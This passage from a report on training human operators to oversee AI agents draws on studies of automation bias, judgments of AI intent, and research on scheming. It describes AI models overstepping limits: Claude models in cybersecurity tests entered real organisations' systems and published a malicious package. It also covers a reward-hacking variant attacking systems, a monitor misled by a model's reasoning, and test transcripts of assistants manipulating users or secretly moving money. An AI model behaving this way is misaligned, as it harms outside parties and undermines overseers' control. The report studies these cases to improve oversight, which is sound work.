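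The remaining weaknesses are also uneven. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues contrast such failures with AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. People who judge a model by what humans find difficult would take this progress as strong evidence that it can count mugs. A training course from 2023 might instead leave operators too doubtful of an agent's mathematics.

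### Forgetting and refresher training

An operator's judgment can also get worse while the agent stays the same, because the operator forgets. Games that reduce biases about people kept much of their effect for two or three months, but knowledge of a particular agent's faults may not last as long. People can practice a general habit, such as looking for evidence against their first idea, in daily life, but operators practice applying a fact such as "this agent confuses customers who share a name" only when they meet those cases and find out what happened.

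None of the experiments on generalisation retested people's judgment after a delay. Dreyfuss and Raux followed parents for three weeks, but recorded only whether they used Dewey, not how well they could tell its good answers from its bad ones. The French school workshop tested pupils two days later. A firm can't tell from these results whether its operators need a refresher after a month, after a year or only when the model changes.

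Researchers would have to separate the effects of forgetting from the effects of changes in the agent. They could train operators on one version, then test one group on that version a month later to measure forgetting, a second group on a new version straight away to measure how much the update reduced their accuracy, and a third group on the new version after a month. Forgetting might help the third group if they forgot a lesson that was no longer true. Giving half of each group a refresher would show whether it restored discrimination or only made people more cautious.

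A refresher that repeats the original course would help operators who have forgotten it, but if the agent has changed, it would reinforce lessons that are no longer true. In that case, a firm could run the old and new versions of the agent on the same cases and let operators practise on those where the results differ. The cases should include tasks that operators have stopped giving the agent, because otherwise they will never find out if it has improved at them.

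Operators can notice large changes themselves. If the old version got 40% of shared names right, ten correct decisions in a row would be almost impossible without a real improvement. The rise in mistakes on the other records, from 2% to 5%, is much harder to notice. A firm would need to run about 580 cases through each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. Few operators could collect that much evidence in their daily work, so the firm or the developer would have to run the comparison and tell them the result.

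## Whether judgments of an agent's intent can be trained

A firm can measure how often an agent makes mistakes by running it on several hundred cases and counting the errors, but it can't measure the agent's aims this way. An audit of the forty deleted customer records would show which ones were true duplicates, but not what the agent was trying to do. Nobody has an answer key for intent that could be used in graded practice. People who agree that operators can learn to judge an agent's accuracy may therefore still disagree about whether they can learn to judge its aims.

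### Why feedback on mistakes reveals little about aims

Bayes' rule shows what is missing. If A and B are two possible explanations of what an agent did, then:

odds of A over B after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if A is true ÷ chance of the evidence if B is true)

Suppose an operator thinks the agent is equally likely to have misunderstood what a duplicate is or to have been trying to reduce the count. The operator then learns that several deletions were wrong. Both explanations make wrong deletions about equally likely, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. The operator could see a hundred more such mistakes and learn a lot about the agent's competence, but the odds between the two aims would still be even.

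The firm could get evidence that changes the odds by running the agent on the same file again and adding that the number of records left at the end doesn't matter. As an invented example, an agent that misunderstands duplicates might still delete the wrong records in 90% of runs, while one that was reducing the count to please the user might do so in only 20%. If the agent deletes them again, the likelihood ratio is 4.5, and the probability of a misunderstanding rises from 50% to 82%. The firm would be judging beliefs about intent by how well they predict behaviour, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance.

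### Substitutes for the right answer

Changing an agent's instructions or incentives, as in this example, is the most practical substitute for knowing its aim. But it can only distinguish between explanations that predict different behaviour. If training had given the agent a strong tendency to shorten files whatever the user wanted, the agent would also ignore the new sentence, and the operator would mistake this tendency for a misunderstanding. An agent might also behave differently because it recognised the rerun as a test.

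Trainers could instead use models that were deliberately trained to have a known tendency. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes a variant that the company made of its Claude Opus 4.8 model. Anthropic trained the variant to be more willing to *reward hack*, which means earning the reward for a task without doing the task as intended. In a simulated exercise that no model could complete honestly, the variant attacked another company's systems in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. A trainer could mix logs from the variant with logs from an ordinary model, ask operators which model produced each log, and calculate their d′.

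But the variant did not attack in the other 62% of runs, so many of its logs might contain nothing for an operator to notice. Its developers also know what they rewarded but may not know exactly what aim the model learned. Operators might learn to recognize quirks of this one artificial model that don't appear in an agent that acquired a bad aim by accident.

Evidence from inside a model has the advantage of not depending on what the model says about itself. Anthropic uses *natural language autoencoders*, which turn a model's internal activity into ordinary text. The text might, for example, describe the model as building a justification for continuing. But the text can contain fabricated details, and that description would also fit a model that was sincerely arguing for continuing. Most operators also have no access to an agent's internals.

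### Videos that change beliefs or behaviour

Changing what people believe about a machine's mind is much easier than checking whether the new belief is true. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* reports two experiments using videos, each less than five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of the videos or none. Participants then rated how far language models possessed each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

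On a 7-point scale, people who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video. People who had watched the machine or tool video did not give lower ratings than people who had watched nothing, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to reduce over-attribution by explaining how models work. This may be partly because some ratings had little room to fall. People outside the companion group rated emotional capacities, a category that included having intentions, at 1.62. But they rated cognitive capacities such as reasoning at 4.47, and the machine and tool videos didn't lower those ratings either.

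People who had watched any video were also more confident in their ratings than people who hadn't (4.95 vs. 4.47). A course could likewise make operators surer of their opinions about an agent's mind without making those opinions more accurate.

The second experiment, nine months later, tested whether the videos affected what people did. Another 604 people answered eight two-choice factual questions, reading a response from a fictional language model called Theta before each answer. Half of Theta's responses were correct, and half contradicted themselves. The companion video again raised people's ratings of mental capacities, but agreement with Theta was between 74% and 77% in all four groups. The machine video reduced agreement with the self-contradicting responses to 57%, compared with 62% across all groups.

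The companion video changed beliefs but had no detectable effect on overall reliance. The machine video reduced one kind of reliance, though it didn't change beliefs about mental capacities. That reduction wasn't necessarily better judgment, because Theta's self-contradicting responses were right as often as its consistent ones, and rejecting more of them would not in itself have produced more right answers. A contradiction is probably a better warning sign in ordinary work than it was in this experiment.

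A larger study, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), also found that people's beliefs about a chatbot can change without a matching change in their behaviour. In the study, 2,400 people in six countries talked to versions of a chatbot that differed in how human they seemed. Participants rated the most humanlike version about 0.39 points higher than the least humanlike one on a 5-point scale of human-likeness, but it did not increase trust in every country. Design choices that raised reported trust in Brazil could lower it in Japan.

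People may not rely much on the beliefs that questionnaires ask about. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 75% of 1,100 people rated a chatbot as conscious or somewhat conscious. But when the researchers asked them to explain in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness or intentions, while 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more active kind of training, modelled on "inoculation" against misinformation. A teacher would explain how language models work and why people tend to see minds in them, then show students a convincing but false answer and reveal the error. Nobody has tested this on judgments of intent, and the false answer would mainly teach students about a model's accuracy rather than its intent.

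An experiment that Reinecke and colleagues describe is a reason for caution about training. Andersen and colleagues told people that the chance of meeting another being in a virtual forest was either 5% or 95%, then sent them through it to look. The forest was empty, but people who had been told 95% reported beings more often. Operators who are taught that agents often have hidden aims may likewise report more of them, and operators who are taught that agents are only machines may report fewer. Either course would change how readily operators report hidden aims (their criterion), but not necessarily how well they distinguish agents that have them from agents that don't (their discrimination).

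### How people assign cause and blame

When an agent's work goes wrong, beliefs about intent affect what people decide caused the harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on such judgments with people in the UK and the US. Participants read a story in which a person used an AI system and the system hacked bank accounts. They rated, from 0 to 100, how far the person and the system had each caused the loss, how much each was to blame and how well each could have foreseen it.

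In the second experiment, with about 160 people, the researchers varied who chose the goal of making money and who chose hacking as the method. In the last version, the AI wanted money because it was seeking power.

| | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and method | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User chose goal, AI chose method | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
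| AI chose goal and method | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

People blamed the AI much more when it had chosen the method. But their ratings of the AI as a cause did not differ significantly between an AI that had chosen a criminal way to carry out an innocent request and one that had set out to gain power. An operator needs to distinguish these cases. A firm might fix an agent that uses bad methods by listing the methods it may use, but an agent with its own goal could look for a way around the list. The participants may have understood this difference, but they were rating blame for one event, not predicting what the AI would do next.

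Participants also blamed an AI less than a person for the same act. A person who decided to hack the banks after an AI made a general request for money received an average blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same decision. A person who told an AI to hack banks was rated 87, and an AI that told a person to do it was rated 57. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse or to act on its own.

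The description of the system also affected how much participants blamed the user. In the fifth experiment, the story divided the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the method, this division reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. The researchers recruited the groups for the two experiments separately, so differences between the participants might explain part of the drop. Still, an incident report that lists an agent's planner, memory and tools separately could make the operator seem less responsible than one that just calls it "the agent".

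These experiments show that people's views about responsibility are a poor substitute for evidence about an agent's aims. They do not show whether people can detect intent, because the stories included what each party had decided. Nobody can score the blame ratings for accuracy either, because blame has no agreed right answer.

### Experts and apparent scheming

Experts also disagree about whether particular AI systems have shown bad intent. Much of the argument is about *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that both fields have relied too much on striking anecdotes.

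The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but her trainers had no estimate of how often such a combination would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. Nim's famous sixteen-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated demands for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

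Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in work on AI. In a well-known story, GPT-4 tricked a hired worker into solving a test meant to keep out robots. But a researcher had suggested the hiring website and done the browsing, and the full transcript isn't public. In one study of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. This shows that the model can underperform, but it may just have been following instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of a "hack" included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones.

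Their remedy is to compare the alarming case with a harmless one of the same form. Suppose researchers tell a model to finish a set of problems at all costs and also to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps working. Before concluding that it resists being shut down, they could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also mention that another is better. If it is just as inconsistent about the desserts, its failure to shut down is little evidence of a wish to survive. Operators could learn to make such comparisons without a theory of machine minds.

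Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, also warn that experts can use words that presuppose the agency they are trying to establish. They suggest the term *agentic tool* for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy, within limits that people set, but without human-like motives. The term is a useful reminder that a system can pursue a goal without resentment, but an operator can't tell from it which goal the system is pursuing or whether it will keep to the limits.

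Refusing to see any aim in an agent's actions can be just as misleading as seeing one everywhere. Calling an action a glitch implies that the agent will not keep finding new ways to achieve the same result. If it tries one blocked route after another, an operator who expects it to give up will be wrong. The explanation that the agent was only following instructions is no more reassuring if the operator plans to give similar instructions again. Summerfield and colleagues think scheming is possible in theory, and want better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

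*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, acknowledges both errors. It argues that a bad action alone doesn't prove bad intent, and that researchers who have investigated worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. A reviewer who always answered "benign" would therefore have been right most of the time so far, but would have a d′ of zero. The post also argues that if an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's wishes, people must recognise this as soon as possible. It calls for *model forensics*, investigations into why a model did what it did.

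### Three readings of the Anthropic incidents

Anthropic's investigation of its own models shows how hard it is to avoid either error. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden text. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. As a result, models entered real organisations' systems. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used login details that one of them had leaked to enter a security company's database.

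Anthropic judged the events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" in its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). (A harness is the software that runs an agent.) The models had mostly written in their reasoning that the systems they attacked were part of the exercise. Anthropic's explanation was plausible, and it attributed the events more to the situation than to the agents' character, as people are taught to do in training against the fundamental attribution error.

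Less than two months later, Anthropic withdrew its claims about what the models had believed, because they rested "solely on what Claude said it believed". By then it had a fourth incident to report and had studied the first three in depth. Its researchers had copied the record of a run up to a certain point, changed one detail and let the model continue many times. These replays could distinguish three readings of what Mythos 5 had done:

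- If the model had made an honest mistake, evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it.
- If it was completely indifferent to harm, even certainty should not have stopped it.
- If it had a hidden goal, it should have concealed its actions or done things unrelated to the task.

The evidence went against the explanation that the model made an honest mistake. When replays gave the model stronger evidence of a real network just before it committed to publishing the package, the share in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went ahead with actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the outputs from the incident one at a time, judged that 79% of them came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted new evidence as coming from a real system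 in only about 1% of its actions.

But when the researchers added a line that plainly identified the host as a live machine on the public internet, the model never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, and 40% if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic also found no concealment, no cooperation with other agents and no goal beyond the assigned task, which counts against a hidden plan. The company concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in a biased way that let it continue.

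Claude Opus 4.7 had done something that looked similar, attacking a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise included it. The table shows how it behaved in replays.

| Change to the record | Only read pages or data | Changed data, tried to get past a login or scanned the system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% |
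| Evidence that the company was real | 50% | 17% |
| Banner on the company's system forbidding access | 21% | 2% |
| Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made almost no difference, but a sign that the model lacked permission made a large one. An operator who thought Opus 4.7 was confused about reality would have chosen the wrong warning. Yet the model hadn't checked whether it had permission, and when questioners asked who had given it permission, it conceded every time that no one had.

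The July account was most favourable to an internal research model, which stopped its attack after recognising a real company. Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign. When researchers replayed the run from the same point, however, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original decision may therefore have been luck. Summerfield and colleagues warn that anecdotes can mislead, and this one may have made the model look better than it was. In another test, the model had explicit permission to abandon a broken task without penalty, and it always did so within four turns of losing its original target. This suggests that it kept going partly because it saw no acceptable way to stop.

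The remaining evidence about Mythos 5 was weaker. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told that they were private, and 13% otherwise. The tool for reading internal activity found signs that the network was real in 44 of the 234 actions where the model had explicitly called it simulated. Anthropic treats these internal findings as inconclusive. The company still trusts a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It does so even though relying on written reasoning misled it in July.

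An automated monitor made a similar mistake. When it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the reasoning's talk of a simulation misled it. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about half. A human operator might do better by judging an agent's actions before reading its stated reasons, much as some systems ask people for their own answer before showing the AI's.

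The replays are limited evidence because each began with a record that already contained questionable actions, which may have encouraged the model to continue, and because other language models graded many of the results. The problem with new simulations built from scratch was that whenever the models took severely harmful actions, they correctly stated that the situation was at least partly fake. Mythos 5 took such actions in 82% of these runs and the newer Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

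The company was also investigating its own product. It has agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, independently examine the incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside researchers to conduct or review investigations into the "motives" behind serious misbehaviour at all AI companies. Another incident, at the UK AI Security Institute, may help to distinguish the model's tendencies from the effects of the accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers there had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so a mistaken connection can't explain what it did.

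### Practising on replays

Replays could provide some of the feedback that judgments of intent usually lack. An operator would read the log of an incident, choose between several explanations and estimate how often the agent would continue after each change, and the trainer would then reveal the measured rates. An operator who estimated that Opus 4.7 would continue 20% of the time after proof that the company was real would be 47 percentage points too low, and would learn something about why the model acted that they couldn't learn from a list of its mistakes. With enough incidents, the trainer could measure whether operators' estimates improved for agents they hadn't seen before.

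No published experiment has tried such a course, and a firm would need many carefully replayed incidents to build one. The course should include misleading logs, both alarming ones with a harmless cause and reassuring ones with a harmful cause. Some logs should omit the agent's reasoning, so that operators practise judging actions without an explanation.

Such practice would teach operators to predict behaviour under tested conditions. If an agent behaved well in every replay and badly only when it had a real opportunity, the trainer's answers would be wrong too, and operators would learn to trust the agent.

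## What operators' errors do to the quality of oversight

An operator who misjudges an agent may approve harmful actions, block sound ones, or spend so long checking the agent's safest work that no time is left for the rest. The damage depends on how often the agent goes wrong and how serious each kind of wrong decision is.

### The expected loss from wrong decisions

Suppose an agent proposes N actions, a share p of them unsound, and an operator approves or blocks each one. Approving an unsound action costs L₁, and blocking a sound one costs L₂. As before, H is the share of sound actions that the operator approves, and F is the share of unsound ones. Then:

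expected loss = N[p·F·L₁ + (1 − p)(1 − H)·L₂]

The table applies this to three invented operators who each review 1,000 actions, 20 of them unsound. Operator A has had no training. Operator B took a course that only made people stricter, so B's d′ is the same as A's. Operator C took a course that made people better at telling sound actions from unsound ones.

| | A: untrained | B: stricter | C: better at telling them apart |
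|---|---|---|---|
| F | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| H | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| d′ | 1.64 | 1.64 | 2.17 |
| Unsound actions approved, of 20 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Sound actions blocked, of 980 | 49 | 129 | 49 |
| Loss if L₁ = 100 and L₂ = 1 | 1,049 | 729 | 649 |
| Loss if L₁ = 5 and L₂ = 1 | 99 | 159 | 79 |

An L₁ of 100 might suit an agent that changes a live database, and an L₁ of 5 an agent that drafts internal summaries. B approves 4 fewer unsound actions than A but blocks 80 more sound ones, so B's extra suspicion reduces the total loss only if approving an unsound action causes more than about 20 times as much loss as blocking a sound one. It therefore reduces the loss in the database job and increases it in the summary job. C does better than A in both jobs, and would do so whatever loss each kind of error caused, because C approves fewer unsound actions without blocking more sound ones.

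A firm could also let every action through without an operator. It would then lose 2,000 in the database job and 100 in the summary job. Even before wages, A's oversight of the summaries is therefore worth almost nothing, and B's is worse than none.

Changing an operator's cut-off sometimes reduces losses more than improving their discrimination does. With A's d′, the best possible cut-off for the database job would approve about 65% of the sound actions and 10% of the unsound ones, for a loss of about 551. C's loss is 649, so a manager would gain more by telling A to be much stricter than by sending A on C's course and leaving the cut-off alone. C could reduce the loss to about 378 by also becoming stricter.

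But strictness has a practical limit. Only 14 of B's 143 blocks stop an unsound action, so colleagues who wait for B's approval would find that about nine blocks in ten were mistaken. They might start to work around B, as people switch off an alarm that keeps going off for no reason.

The formula also leaves out the time spent checking, treats every unsound action as equally harmful, and holds H and F fixed. In practice, an operator may be worst at spotting the most harmful unsound actions, or may get worse at checking as the day goes on.

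### Radiologists who see wrong suggestions

Medical imaging offers some of the clearest evidence of how often skilled people approve an AI's mistakes. For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which probably encouraged the radiologists to trust it. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

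| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that exaggerated the danger. Over-reliance can therefore cause needless alarm as well as missed disease. For example, an operator who puts too much trust in an agent that screens invoices for fraud will delay payments to honest suppliers it flags by mistake.

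The fall in accuracy is not an exact measure of the harm the suggestions did, because it compares different mammograms, and the radiologists did not also rate the 12 without suggestions. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, far more often than would be acceptable in a working product. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that such studies do not establish how much harm relying on AI does or how long it lasts.

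*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers interpreted the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

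In another experiment, advanced trainees were almost unaffected by wrong advice. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Early-stage residents chose the correct next step 77.3% of the time when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced residents' share hardly changed (90.7% and 89.3%).

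The early-stage residents had some suspicion of the AI's wrong estimates but often followed them anyway. Their median confidence in the AI's estimates was 4 out of 5 when the estimates were right and 3 when they were wrong, while advanced residents' confidence fell from 5 to 1. The groups differed in radiology training, not in lessons about AI, which suggests that knowing the work well may protect an operator more than knowing about the agent. However, the wrong estimates were at least 33 percentage points off, and the reports spelled out the findings that contradicted them. Subtler errors in real images might have misled the advanced residents too.

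Patients may still be safer with the AI. Sánchez also describes MASAI, a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 women, in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Even if wrong suggestions mislead readers, the readers can still do better overall when such suggestions are rare. In the formula, a high F does little damage when p is small enough, unless L₁ is very large.

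### Checking in the wrong places

An operator can work hard and still look in the wrong place. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking experiment with radiologists. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the radiologists' eyes stopped less often and for less time on the image, and their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%. They spent 34 seconds on images with four or more AI marks and 25 seconds on images with none.

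An agent could mark the deletions it is unsure about for the operator. The marks would help if they were accurate, but the operator would probably give the unmarked deletions less attention than before, making any mistake the agent had failed to notice harder to catch.

Managers also direct attention when they decide which cases a person should see. A common method is to accept the AI's answer when it is confident and send the rest to people. This worked in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study that checked the accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences. The AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority verdict of several people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy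 to 89.3%, and also showing people the evidence the AI found raised it to 91.3%.

People over-relied on the AI when the researchers showed them its verdict and confidence as well as the evidence. As people improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and help that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate. A firm that trains its operators well may therefore have to remove aids that were useful when they were beginners.

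Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same approach on a wider range of tasks and found almost no gain in accuracy. Their 1,886 questions covered general knowledge, long documents, difficult science and deception by AI assistants. Adding people's answers to those of GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

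The researchers then examined 122 questions on which the model was unsure, where human judgment should have been most useful. People saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, before giving their own.

| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy without help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People's accuracy with the model's two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
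| Adopted the model's suggestion | 77% | 61% |

People adopted the model's suggestions on 61% of the questions it got wrong, nearly as often as on those it got right. By the usual formula, d′ for these decisions is only about 0.46. But when people adopted a suggestion on a question the model had got wrong, they were still right 22% of the time, presumably because one of the two answers on the screen was correct. They therefore adopted a wrong suggestion on only about 48% of these questions. The suggestions also didn't make them less accurate than people working alone, who got four in five of these questions wrong.

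The oversight failed because people added little where the model needed correcting. The participants were lay people, and specialists might have corrected more of the model's errors in fields such as science. But a firm that sends its hardest cases to a generalist reviewer should expect a similar result.

The deception questions are the closest to an operator's work. People read a transcript of an AI assistant and judged whether its behaviour was suspicious. In one set, Hidden Agenda, the assistant posed as a tutor while trying to get the user to do something unsafe, such as clicking a suspicious link. People were right about 83% of these transcripts and the model was right about 82%, but they made different mistakes. People noticed manipulation, such as an attempt to obtain a researcher's email address, while the model detected technical threats. Across all the deception questions, the model's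 confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong, so a firm could not use it to decide which transcripts a person should read.

Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and giving people only those the model was unsure about. The test included only a few deception questions, and all of them came out wrong. In one case, an assistant posing as a gardening tutor was trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model produced ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, but none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent had secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 questions about matters such as spreadsheet columns, answered them all confidently and sent none to a person. The same flaw could plausibly occur in an office where operators work through a checklist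 that an agent has written.

### How often people approve and interrupt agents

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how large numbers of people respond when Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asks for permission. Users approved 97% of its requests to run individual commands but rejected 39% of its plans for the work ahead.

An attentive operator could also approve 97% of commands, because most are harmless. Users may also reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. But the contrast fits what Anthropic calls "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, where people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

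The company tested this with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a special environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

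F, the share of dangerous commands that the testers approved, was 86.4%. Anthropic does not report the same figure for harmless commands, so the testers' d′ is unknown. If they approved 97% of harmless commands, the rate among ordinary users, d′ would be about 0.78. Detection fell from 17% to 5% during a session, but this might not mean that people became worse at recognising danger. If d′ stayed constant, a small shift in the cut-off would be enough to cause that fall, and would raise approvals of harmless commands from 97% to about 99.5%. Training in how to recognise dangerous commands might not prevent this, because the testers may have known what a dangerous command looked like but stopped reading.

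An automated check, which Anthropic now uses by default instead of most permission requests, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through, or about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that it blocked. Using both together would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these figures to promote the automated check. The experiment measured how many dangerous commands the check stopped but not how many harmless ones it would have blocked, so readers can't calculate the check's expected loss. Testers may also have taken less care in an artificial environment than they would with their own files. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

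By June 2026, many Claude Code users had stopped reviewing each command. Nearly half of those who used it from the command line had written a rule that automatically approved some commands, and most of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

However, experienced users don't necessarily stop supervising. In jc-aiwiki's summary of a February 2026 Anthropic report on Claude Code, new users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%. But users also interrupted the agent more as they gained experience, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% at the start. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users step in when something seems unusual.

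Experienced users may interrupt the agent more because they have learned where their attention is useful. A simpler explanation is that people who approve every step have little need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next request. People who had used the agent 750 times also presumably liked it more than those who gave up after ten. The figures count interruptions without showing whether they were justified, so they show that supervision changed but not whether it improved.

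### Training certificates and false assurance

Managers usually know which operators have completed a course but not how many unsound actions each of them approves, so they may take completion as evidence of good judgement. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research centre, warns in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" that relieves them of worrying about the AI. A training certificate can strengthen that belief without improving the oversight. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, for instance, physicians with 20 hours of training still diagnosed less accurately when they were given flawed advice.

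False assurance can do harm even when a course works. Suppose training reduces operator A's F from 50% to 40% and leaves H at 95%. In the database job, the expected loss falls from 1,049 to 849. But if the firm then trusts its certified operator enough to give the agent less familiar work, in which 4% of actions are unsound instead of 2%, the expected loss rises to 1,648, which is 57% more than before the course.

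Certifying operators can also shift blame from the firm to the operator. If a trained operator approves a disastrous command after 60 harmless ones, an investigator may conclude that the operator ignored the training. Anthropic's experiment suggests that nearly everyone would have approved the command, and that the firm should ask why one person had to make 61 decisions.

A firm could certify operators on performance by planting faulty actions in their normal work, as Anthropic did with its testers. Twenty planted faults would be too few to tell operator C reliably from operator A, so the firm would have to plant many more or pool the results of all its operators. Pooled results would show whether the course works but not which operators it worked for. The test should also include sound actions that look odd, so that operators can't pass by blocking anything unusual.

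The certificate may also go out of date while the operator is using the AI every day. In a study Sánchez describes, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before AI assistance became routine and in 22.4% afterwards. The study had no control group, so something else may have caused the fall. If the AI did cause it, the doctors lost some of the skill they would need to notice its mistakes.

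### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains separate rules on AI literacy and on human oversight. In the Act, "operator" means a business such as a developer or importer, and the people this report calls operators are described as staff or as those responsible for oversight.

Article 4 of the AI Act covers AI literacy and applies to companies that provide AI systems (providers) or use them professionally (deployers). It originally required them to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who deal with AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the new version, in force since 27 July 2026, which requires companies to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Companies must still take account of people's knowledge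 and experience and of how those people will use the system, but they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual.

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that the stricter duty did not suit every kind of company and especially burdened smaller ones. The European Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply. A firm can probably satisfy Article 4 by offering suitable courses, without finding out whether they improved anyone's judgment. That may be reasonable for a small business that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, but it means compliance with Article 4 is not evidence of effective oversight.

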